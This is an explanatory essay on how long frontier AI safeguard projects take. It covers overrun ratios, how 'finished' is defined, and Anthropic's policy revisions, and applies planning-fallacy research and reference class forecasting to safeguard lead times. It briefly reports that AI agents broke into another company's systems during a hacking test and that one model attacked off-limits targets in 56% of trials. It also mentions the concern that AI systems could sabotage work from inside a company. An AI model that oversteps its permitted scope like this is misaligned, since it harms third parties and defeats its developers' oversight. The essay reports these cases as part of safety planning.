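# Schedule Overruns in AI Safeguard Projects and How Much Lead Time to Allow for Them

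## Two uncertain dates and the gap between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models try to finish their protective measures before a model can do serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody knows in advance when a model will first have the dangerous ability or when the protective measures will be ready. Planners have put a great deal of work into forecasting the first date, but have often taken the second from the project plan. Projects tend to finish later than planned, and the length of the delay determines how early the work has to start.

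### Thresholds and safeguards

A dangerous capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that its developer is unwilling to leave unprotected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI uses two grades, High and Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.

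To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers test it on tasks that stand in for the dangerous work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ties each threshold to a measurable score on such tasks. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of work.) METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published safety policies of this general kind by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and all twelve describe some safeguard on the models they release.

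The word "safeguard" covers several different kinds of work. Misuse classifiers are models that read users' requests and the main model's answers, and block what looks dangerous. An October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) puts them in a four-layer system: limits on who can use which version of the model, classifiers that score an answer as the model writes it, slower classifiers that check more closely, and a process for finding and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions).

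Securing a model's weights is a separate job. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, points out in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that a thief could then train the refusals out of it. Anthropic's planned controls include requiring several people to approve any access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait.

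Other safeguards deal with the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. Alignment checks test whether a model keeps to what its developer intends. OpenAI built one after some of its agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. The check gave models very hard hacking tasks with tempting off-limits targets nearby. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and the newer Astra model in none.

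Some safeguard work is engineering, and people can estimate fairly well how long it will take. The rest includes research, and Anthropic warned in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that progress on one research goal "may be hard to predict".

Painter bases the case for having the safeguard first on an if-then commitment. If a model shows a given ability, the matching protection must be in place, and a company that cannot provide it halts further development until it can. Applying this rule to each ability gives the company a list of the protections it needs and the ability each must be ready for. Work on them has to begin before there is clear evidence of the danger, because by the time that evidence is available, the model already exists. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

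Companies differ in how firmly they commit to this order. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic used to imply that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, explain that the company dropped this implied commitment in February 2026, arguing that it would fall behind competitors who did not stop. The due date for safeguards also depends on the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High grade needs its safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical grade needs them during development.

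### One project on a timeline

Suppose a developer starts work on a safeguard on 1 January 2027 and plans to finish in twelve months. Its forecasters think there is a 50% chance that, by 1 July 2028, a model will have the ability the safeguard is meant to guard against.

| Date | Event | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Safeguard work starts | 0 |
| 1 January 2028 | Planned safeguard date | 12 |
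| 1 July 2028 | Forecast (median) capability date | 18 |

The *capability date* is the date on which a model first has a given ability. The *safeguard date* is the date on which the safeguards for that ability are finished, as judged by a test the developer set in advance. Both dates are uncertain, and the table gives only estimates of them. *Lead time* is the time from the start of the safeguard work to the forecast capability date, which is 18 months here. The *gap* is the time from the planned safeguard date to the forecast capability date, which is six months here. Lead time therefore equals the planned duration of the work plus the gap.

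A capability date can be hard to determine, even in hindsight. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical grade in cybersecurity. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Astra presumably had the ability before either announcement.

How the project turns out needs two more terms. The *baseline* is the first dated estimate that a project has to answer to, before any revision; in the example it is twelve months. The *overrun ratio* is the actual duration divided by the baseline duration. A project that takes its planned twelve months has a ratio of 1.0, and one that takes eighteen has a ratio of 1.5. The developer is ready if

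**start date + planned duration × overrun ratio falls on or before the capability date.**

If the capability forecast is exactly right, the project in the table can absorb a ratio of actual to planned duration of up to 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5. For any plan, this limit is the lead time divided by the planned duration, so the same gap covers a smaller percentage overrun on a longer project. A six-month gap covers an overrun of 50% on a twelve-month project but only 25% on a two-year one.

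### Later on average, and more spread out

In an invented example, ten finished projects have overrun ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.4. The P50 is the ratio that half of the projects do not exceed, which is 1.2. Eight out of ten do not exceed 1.6, so that is the P80, and the P90 is 2.1. The average is 1.5, well above the P50, largely because of the project at 3.4. Without it, the average would be about 1.3. A distribution with most values bunched at the low end and a few far above them is right-skewed, and those few values are its tail. Project durations are often right-skewed because a job can finish only so early but can run late almost without limit.

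Overruns move the safeguard date later on average, so a twelve-month plan becomes eighteen months of work. They also widen the range of possible dates, which in this case runs from about 11 to about 41 months after the start.

A planner who knows that such work runs late can multiply the planned duration by the average ratio. In the example, that ratio is 1.5, which gives a six-month gap. If every project ran over by exactly half, all ten would be ready on 1 July 2028. With the ratios in the list, the projects at 1.6, 2.1 and 3.4 are still unfinished on that day. The average is the same in both cases, so these three miss the date only because the ratios vary. Multiplying by the P50 instead allows 14.4 months, and half of the projects miss.

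To have eight of the ten safeguards ready, the developer needs a lead time of 19.2 months, a little more than the average calls for. Having nine ready takes 25.2 months, and having all ten ready takes nearly 41, which leaves a gap of 29 months after the planned end of a one-year project.

So far the capability date has been fixed. Suppose instead that a model could gain the ability 12, 18 or 24 months after the work starts, each equally likely, and that this timing is independent of how the safeguard project goes.

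| Ability arrives after | Ready if the work takes exactly 12 months | Ready with the ten ratios above |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 18 months | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 24 months | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A planner who forecasts the capability date carefully but takes the safeguard date from the plan is looking at the middle column, and sees no reason to worry. When both dates are uncertain, the chance of being ready is 60%. Errors in the capability forecast do not cancel out, even though the capability is as likely to arrive early as late. If it arrives six months early, four more projects miss. If it arrives six months late, only one more is ready, because two of the three projects unfinished at 18 months overrun by much longer.

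### Why planners watch the capability date

Part of the explanation is that the policies set thresholds for a model's capabilities, test the model against them, and base what the developer must do on the results. Shah and colleagues write that developers can prepare safeguards on suitable timescales, based on forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. To do that, a developer also needs a forecast of how long the preparation will take. Anthropic's original policy had a safety margin, but it was a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models it tested and dangerous ones, and it did not specify how many months to allow for finishing safeguards. The company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support a precise one.

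Capability forecasts have also moved a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey only a year before. According to the review, the field has no body of resolved forecasts to check its accuracy against. Safeguard projects are easier to learn from in this respect, because each finished project has start and finish dates to compare with the plan.

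To the developer, though, the safeguard date feels more like a decision than a forecast, because its own staff do the work and it sets the budget. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and there is no obvious reason why safeguard teams would be exempt.

Overruns seem to matter little for safeguards that developers can add quickly to the way they already train models. If such a safeguard takes four weeks, running over by half adds two weeks. Shah and colleagues favour safeguards of this kind because they think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Security is harder to do quickly, at least for small companies. Painter mentions the worry that a developer with 30 staff might have to stop everything else and put the whole team on its information-security requirements.

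### What a late safeguard leads to

When the ability arrives before the safeguard, the developer can release the model or use it internally while the safeguard work continues, or hold the model back until that work is done. In 2026 OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release, and Anthropic delayed a model whose misuse classifiers were not good enough, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

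Holding a model back is expensive, and rivals may not do the same. It can also protect less than it appears to, because people and automated systems inside the company go on using the model unless the company stops them as well. Some of the danger lies in what the model might do there. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarded trial and error). Under such a rule, a late safeguard would delay training as well as release.

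A late safeguard may also bias the judgement about the capability date. Williams and Freund report that this was one reason for Anthropic's policy rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold would trigger very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. That incentive is strongest when safeguards are well behind schedule, and test results are often ambiguous enough for it to affect the decision. The two dates in the readiness condition are then no longer independent estimates, because the people who need the safeguards to be on time also influence the date they are due.

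## Deciding what counts as finished and which plan to measure against

The staff who build a safeguard usually also decide when it is finished. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. A pause like this ends when somebody judges that the measures have caught up, and that judgement is easy to distort if nobody has defined catching up beforehand. The planner's first step is therefore to write down the test that ends the project and the estimate that its progress will be measured against.

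### Five possible finish lines

This example uses the twelve-month project from the timeline above, with a forecast capability date 18 months after the start. The months in this table are invented.

| Finish line | What has to be true | Month reached | Ratio to the 12-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | The team has written down what the safeguard must do | 3 | 0.25 |
| Built | The safeguard works on a test system | 11 | 0.92 |
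| Tested by attackers | Hired attackers fail to beat it in a fixed number of hours | 15 | 1.25 |
| Running on every relevant model | Every model with the ability sits behind it, including copies that partners host | 18 | 1.5 |
| Confirmed by outsiders | An independent reviewer has checked the tests and the coverage | 21 | 1.75 |

The same project finished a month early if the team stops counting when the safeguard is built, but nine months late, and three months after the forecast capability date, if the team counts until the outside check is done. A safeguard that runs only on a test system doesn't protect anyone, so for setting lead time, a safeguard should count as finished no earlier than when it is running on every relevant model and has passed the attack test. Whether to include the outside check depends on whether the company would release the model without one.

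The estimate and the actual duration have to end at the same milestone. If the twelve-month estimate covered only building, a ratio of 1.75 combines slow work with steps that nobody scheduled. This doesn't affect whether the safeguard was ready in time, but it matters a lot when a planner uses the ratio to forecast a project whose plan includes testing from the start.

Published safety policies leave much of this open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company showed that its measures against misuse or theft were sufficient for the thresholds it had set. None set a numerical target for misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Companies tended to promise to develop measures, and several, including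 Amazon and Meta, listed measures without tying them to capability levels. Such wording could let a company keep its promise without showing that the safeguard works. The review scored only documents, though, and companies may do more in practice than they promise.

Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and its policy at the time combined several definitions of "finished" in one standard. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model needed ASL-3 once it could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to show by red-teaming (having skilled testers attack the system) that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. A footnote left open the number of hours and the pass mark, because the right threshold would depend on how well the company could monitor and patch. Anthropic also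 had to document that the criteria held on partners' platforms. It needed only to develop plans for outside audits of its security.

Anthropic declared its ASL-3 standard in force on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights as preliminary. It also lists reducing exceptions to the company's controls, and bypasses of them, among the remaining work. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. A strict reviewer could date the safeguards months later than May, while another could call the project early because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

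One goal on Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of dated safety goals it began publishing in 2026, defines completion more precisely. The company would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. A project can fail that test, although Anthropic would judge the result itself, in a report comparing the two sets of findings.

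### The estimate to measure against

The baseline is the first dated estimate, so someone has to record it when it appears, along with what it counts as finished and the date the work started. The start date can change the ratio of actual to planned time. Suppose a team has already worked for six months when it publishes a plan to finish in twelve more, and it then takes eighteen more. The ratio is 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5, if counted from publication, and 24 ÷ 18, or 1.33, if counted from the start of the work. Either start date works if every project in the record follows the same rule.

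It also helps to note how confident the team was. Anthropic describes its Roadmap goals as ambitious but achievable, and it had only moderate confidence in the red-teaming goal. A date chosen to stretch a team may be earlier than the team's median forecast, and the overrun ratio then partly measures ambition. If a team has both a target and a median forecast, the planner should keep both and always use the same one as the baseline.

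Some safeguards have no announced completion date. In October 2024, Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls without saying when any of them would be ready, because the standard would apply whenever a model needed it. People outside the company therefore can't calculate an overrun ratio for that work.

### A requirement that moves

Safeguards against misuse and theft have to work against people who keep trying to defeat them. Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks for Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, and Anthropic fixed those and planned to patch new ones within days to weeks. Its policy called for re-approving the safeguards at least once a year. In the 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its criteria for novice weapon-making but cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that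 a safeguard will still work six months later.

The requirement also rises as models become more capable. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could help novices needed protection against thieves without state backing. Anthropic expected a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme to need the next level of protection, which it had not yet described in detail. Evidence can also go out of date as models improve. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies end. An outside review of a safeguard could have the same problem.

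A planner can fix the requirement on the day the project starts or tie it to whatever model exists at the capability date. The 2026 policy sets a fixed requirement that classifiers be at least as robust as the company's first set. Because the test stays the same throughout the project, the overrun ratio has a clear meaning and can be compared with those of other projects. But a safeguard can pass the test and still be inadequate for the model it has to guard.

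The ASL-3 deployment standard specified a required result, that safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic had moved to standards of this kind in October 2024 so that it could adapt as it learned more about the risks. They are closer to what matters for preventing harm, but the team cannot know at the start how much work it has taken on, and the safeguard date now depends partly on the capability date. They also leave more to judgement just when the company most wants to release. Stelling and colleagues favour specifying measures in advance, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

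The planner can measure against both the original requirement and the moving one. Suppose the twelve-month project passes its fixed test in month 15, for a ratio of 1.25. In month 18 the developers learn that the new model helps trained teams as well as novices, and strengthening the safeguard takes five more months. Measured against the moving requirement, the ratio is 23 ÷ 12, or about 1.9. The record should show 1.25 for the original job and list the five months separately as "requirement rose". The 1.25 measures how well the team estimated the job it knew about, and 23 months is the lead time the project needed.

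### How an overrun drops out of the record

Resetting the target date can hide an overrun. Suppose a team plans for twelve months, sees in month ten that it will need eighteen, publishes a new plan and finishes in month eighteen. It is on time against the new plan, but it took 1.5 times as long as the original plan allowed. The record should keep the first date and list every later one with the reason for the change. Anthropic does something like this for its Roadmap, moving completed or meaningfully modified goals to an archive page. For the red-teaming goal, that page keeps the original wording and target date.

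Cutting a project's scope can be a sensible response to a slip, but it hides the overrun if the project is recorded only as "finished". Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before declaring it in force. In the 31 March 2025 version, Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In the 14 May version, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk and excluded any insider who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them. Employees who needed the weights still had to get a second person's approval, but the standard no longer required the company to be able to stop them.

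Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. It also thought the relatively few employees able to steal the weights would add little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate a junior researcher's work. For those models, the company worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which generally doesn't involve stealing weights.

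Critics answered that the number might not be small, since the policy neither gives it nor explains which systems count. Criminal groups, which the standard still covers, often get in by taking over an employee's account. The critics added that ASL-3 has to hold until a model reaches the next level, when the weights could be worth far more to a thief. Because of the timing, some suspected that Anthropic could not meet the March wording. That is possible but unproven. Anthropic may have met it with measures too burdensome to keep up, and its activation report compares its controls only with the May wording. A fair record would include both that the narrower standard came into force on 22 May 2025 and that nobody has publicly shown that the March requirement on insiders was met by then.

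**The goal is withdrawn.** In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped the promise in March 2025, arguing that thresholds do not fall into neat levels and that reviewing all of them at each upgrade would be better. Two months later it reached ASL-3 with the ASL-4 safeguards still undefined. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that a company should distinguish between clarifying a commitment and abandoning it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company has a rigorous process for changes. Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, though it had not published the warning tests it had also promised. The promise was due when Anthropic reached ASL-3, so the entry should read "unfinished when due" and give the company's reason.

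Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, withdrew much more. The old version required security strong enough to stop state-level thieves for any model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The new version keeps essentially the same threshold but makes security of that strength, roughly level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, a recommendation to the whole industry. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to research unusually strong security, keep central logs of its AI development that AI systems check for threats, and have outsiders review its risk reports. Williams and Freund point out that the existing ASL-3 protections stay in place.

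Anthropic also removed its lower threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. This also removed a promise to make the case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold.

Besides worry about falling behind competitors, Anthropic gave reasons that affect what counts as finished. It could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might find the higher requirements impossible to meet. RAND describes its top level as "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

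Williams and Freund accept much of this and prefer openness about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They still think Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. I don't think either side's argument changes the entry in an overrun record, which should list state-proof security as a requirement that was unfinished on 24 February 2026. The requirement had no due date, so an overrun ratio can't be calculated. A reviewer who reads only the current policy would not know that anything was outstanding.

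Outsiders can reconstruct these cases because Anthropic publishes its old versions and a log of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that without such logs outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from reasonable adaptation. A company that publishes no log may therefore appear to meet its deadlines more often than one that does.

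If a project has a baseline but was withdrawn or is unfinished, the planner should record it as "at least this late". For example, a twelve-month goal that a company withdraws in month 18 has a ratio of at least 1.5. Suppose that, among the ten invented projects from the earlier example, with ratios from 0.9 to 3.4, the companies had given up on the three slowest at 1.5 times the planned duration. If the planner drops those three, the remaining seven have an average of 1.13 and a P80 of 1.3. A planner who wanted an 80% chance of being ready would then allow 15.6 months for a one-year project, which is long enough for only six of the original ten. If the planner instead enters all three as "at least 1.5", the P50 stays at 1.2 and the P80 becomes "at least 1.5", which is less exact than the true 1.6 but not misleading.

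An early withdrawal is less informative. If a company abandons a twelve-month goal in month six, the planner knows only that the ratio of actual to planned time is at least 0.5, which is true of almost any project. The reason for the withdrawal then matters more than the ratio. If the company cancelled the model that needed the safeguard, the project is little evidence of how long such work takes. If the team concluded that it could not build the safeguard, the planner should probably count the project in the tail of the distribution.

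## Estimating from past projects instead of from the plan

A record of overrun ratios helps only if planners forecast from it, and the planning fallacy leads people to estimate from the plan instead. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named the fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They published the argument as an article in 1979, and it became the basis of a forecasting method that British transport planners adopted in 2004.

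### The view from inside a project

A forecaster can look at the steps in the plan and the skill of the team, or at how similar cases turned out. Psychologists now call these the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people's estimates are too short because they rely on the inside view and neglect the outside one. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each of these problems is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time leaves them all out. But if ten independent problems each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

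Adding a margin to the plan seldom makes the estimate accurate, because people start from the planned figure and adjust too little. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects usually take, without trying to guess what will go wrong.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of seeing the problem on one of his own projects. A team in Israel was developing a high-school curriculum, and its members each wrote down how long they thought the work would take. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later, more than three times its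 longest estimate.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the effect under more controlled conditions in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked them to predict, as accurately as they could, the day they would hand it in. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well as it possibly could and as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

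| | Average days after the call | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

On average, the theses took 1.6 times as long as the students' best guesses. The true figure is higher, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped counting two semesters later. More than half of the students took longer than their own worst-case estimates, so a team's worst case may be too early to serve as its P90. Students who predicted longer times generally did take longer (the correlation was 0.77). This is a reason to multiply a team's estimate by a ratio from past projects instead of discarding it.

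The students were probably not just trying to look good. In a second study, of everyday tasks, the researchers told some participants that they would check the predictions against the results, and these participants were as optimistic as the rest. For academic work, participants were on average 74% sure of meeting their dates, and 37% met them. In a third study, participants thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% about past experience and 3% about what might go wrong. When they explained why an earlier project of their own had been late, they tended to give more temporary and project-specific reasons than when they explained a friend's lateness. A safeguard team could easily do the same, for instance by blaming its last delay on one supplier.

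Recalling past projects does not help much on its own. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students given no prompt expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how earlier assignments had gone, and was still a day too optimistic. A third group was asked to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and to describe how that might happen. This group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% met their own date, compared with 29% of the group given no prompt. Individual predictions in all three groups still missed by almost two days on average, but in the third group the predictions that were too late balanced those that were too early. A planner who corrects for optimism therefore still needs enough lead time to cover predictions that turn out too early.

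People who predict when someone else will finish tend to guess too late. The researchers gave new participants information about individual students from the unprompted group and asked when each student would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too late, while the students' own predictions had been 1.3 days too early. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students. An outside reviewer's date for a safeguard may therefore be too late, but that error usually does less harm than having no safeguard when a dangerous model arrives.

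Discussing an estimate within the team may make it worse. In a later experiment by Buehler and others, people who estimated together thought more positively about things like their own skill and their team-mates' ability, according to the British Psychological Society's summary. The experimenters suggested collecting individual forecasts and combining them.

### Other reasons projects finish late

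Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks honest optimism explains only some of the lateness. He argues that where projects compete for money, promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. He calls this strategic misrepresentation and credits earlier work by Wachs. As evidence, he notes that forecasters admitted to the practice in interviews, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years, although forecasters should have learned from honest mistakes. Because better methods don't help when someone wants the forecast to be wrong, Flyvbjerg proposes accountability through independent reviewers, a halt to projects with inflated forecasts, and penalties for people who repeatedly mislead.

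Projects can also run late when nobody is biased. Suppose a company asks five teams how long they would need to build the same safeguard, and each would in fact need 12 months. Their honest estimates are 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months, which average 12. The company picks the eight-month plan, and the work takes 12 months, for an overrun ratio of 1.5. A planner can correct for this by moving the winning estimate towards the average of all the bids. A planner can also use overrun ratios from past projects that won approval in the same way, because those ratios already include the effect of picking a low estimate.

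Love and colleagues, who study construction, put more weight on growth in scope after approval. They argue that projects finish late partly because they are no longer the projects that were estimated. Flyvbjerg replies that the root cause is still bias, presumably because a realistic planner would have expected some growth. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) compared overruns measured from early and late planning estimates. The typical overrun was the same for both, but the large overruns were larger when measured from early estimates. This suggests that few projects change scope drastically and that those few are among the projects with the largest overruns. Delays from scope growth count towards lead time whether the growth is due to bias or bad luck.

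| Explanation | Correction | In a company's safeguard team |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Forecast from the record | Likely |
| Deliberate understatement | Independent forecast, with consequences for misleading ones | Less likely at the start, more likely once a model is waiting |
| Choice of the most optimistic plan | Pull the estimate towards the average of the alternatives | Possible when choosing between designs |
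| Growth in scope | Record the original requirement and allow time for it to rise | Very likely |

A safeguard team doesn't have to win approval for its project the way a city does for a railway, because the company's own policy calls for the work. The team may still promise an early date to keep scarce engineers. The pressure to do so is probably strongest when a finished model is waiting for the safeguard and nobody wants to announce another six-month delay. Scope growth is the hardest cause of overruns to avoid, because the standard a safeguard must meet keeps rising.

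How well other industries' records apply to safeguard projects depends on what caused the delays. If railways ran late mainly because cities competed for funds, their ratios would overstate the lateness of safeguard teams, which face less of that competition. If the main cause was scope growth, railway ratios could be too low, because safeguards may have to be redesigned as AI becomes more capable, and tunnels have no comparable problem.

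### Reference class forecasting

The method that turns the outside view into a number is reference class forecasting. For the twelve-month safeguard in the earlier example, the planner would:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of finished projects similar enough to this one to be informative.
2. Calculate each project's overrun ratio and put the ratios in order.
3. Place the safeguard within that distribution. Without good evidence that it differs from the others, the planner treats it as a random member.
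4. Decide how much risk of lateness to accept, and read off the uplift. For a 20% risk, the uplift is the P80 ratio minus one. A P80 of 1.6 means adding 60%, which makes 19.2 months.

Britain was the first to use the method in practice. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) set out uplifts for the Department for Transport, and promoters seeking government money for transport projects had to apply them. These uplifts are for cost, not time.

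| Type of project | Projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

A promoter with a £100 million road budget who accepts a 20% risk therefore asks for £132 million. Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper also works through a £300 million metro. It gives £504 million for a 20% risk, but the figure should be £471 million, because £504 million matches the paper's 68% uplift for a 10% risk.

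He recommends the 50% column only for investors who can accept a high risk or who have many projects, so that savings on one pay for overruns on another. Finishing one safeguard early doesn't make up for finishing another late in this way. For example, having the biological classifiers ready early doesn't make a model's weights harder to steal. A planner will therefore usually want the P80 or higher.

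The first recorded use was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the plan for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, or about £320 million in all. Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million at the P50 and £400 million at the P80. It warned that even these were probably low, because the uplifts assume a project is ready for a decision to build, and the tram was at an earlier stage. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. One overrun doesn't show that the P80 was wrong, since a fifth of projects should exceed it, but both of Arup's estimates were closer than the promoter's.

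Teams often say that their project is different, and sometimes they are right. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on past projects. Kahneman and Tversky offered a way to give partial credit. The planner asks how often judgements like the team's have correctly picked which of two projects would do better, and calls that share *p*. Then:

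**corrected ratio = class average + (2*p* − 1) × (team's ratio − class average)**

Suppose projects in the class took 1.5 times as long as planned on average, but the team has built a classifier before and expects a ratio of 1.1. If such judgements are right 60% of the time, the corrected ratio is 1.42, and a twelve-month plan becomes 17 months. If they are right 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.26, and the plan becomes about 15 months. If they are right only half the time, the ratio stays at 1.5.

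Knowing more about the project also narrows the range of outcomes less than people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 between forecasts and results makes the range only 8% narrower than that of the whole class.

A longer allowance may make the work take longer. In the computer-assignment experiment, students took 4.3 days to do an hour's work when they had one week and 9.1 days when they had two. Flyvbjerg worries similarly about budgets and quotes a construction saying that reserves get spent because they are there. The planner can keep the team's own target at twelve months and put the extra months in the gap.

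### Does the method make forecasts more accurate?

Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their method. The Department for Transport's 2020 update reviews studies that have since tried to, and these mostly support the method. However, Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the update, holds Flyvbjerg's database and so has an interest in the result.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) is perhaps the most relevant test, because it covers time as well as cost. It used 56 construction projects to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random durations for the parts of a plan, and with earned value management, which projects the final result from progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best. The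 study also tried four reference classes, from a whole sector down to a single company, and the company's own past projects gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

A study of 420 building projects in Turkey built forecasts from three quarters of the projects and tested them on the rest. The method gave the best cost forecasts at the early stages, but two other statistical techniques did better once the design was complete. In Saudi Arabia, a model that used the causes of past overruns did better than this method. The update also cites work on nine offshore wind farms, where adding 30% to the schedule made on-time delivery much more likely. A longer schedule is always easier to meet, so that result isn't evidence that the method is accurate.

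A study of 65 projects at one chemical company concluded that the method suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, an independent review of the update, De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) also doubted that its uplifts suited small projects. They agreed that an outside view is the best choice early on, when little detail exists. But they wanted the department to check its forecasts since 2004 against actual costs, and to test the method on projects left out of the calculation. They also thought that machine-learning forecasts built from detailed plans could do better.

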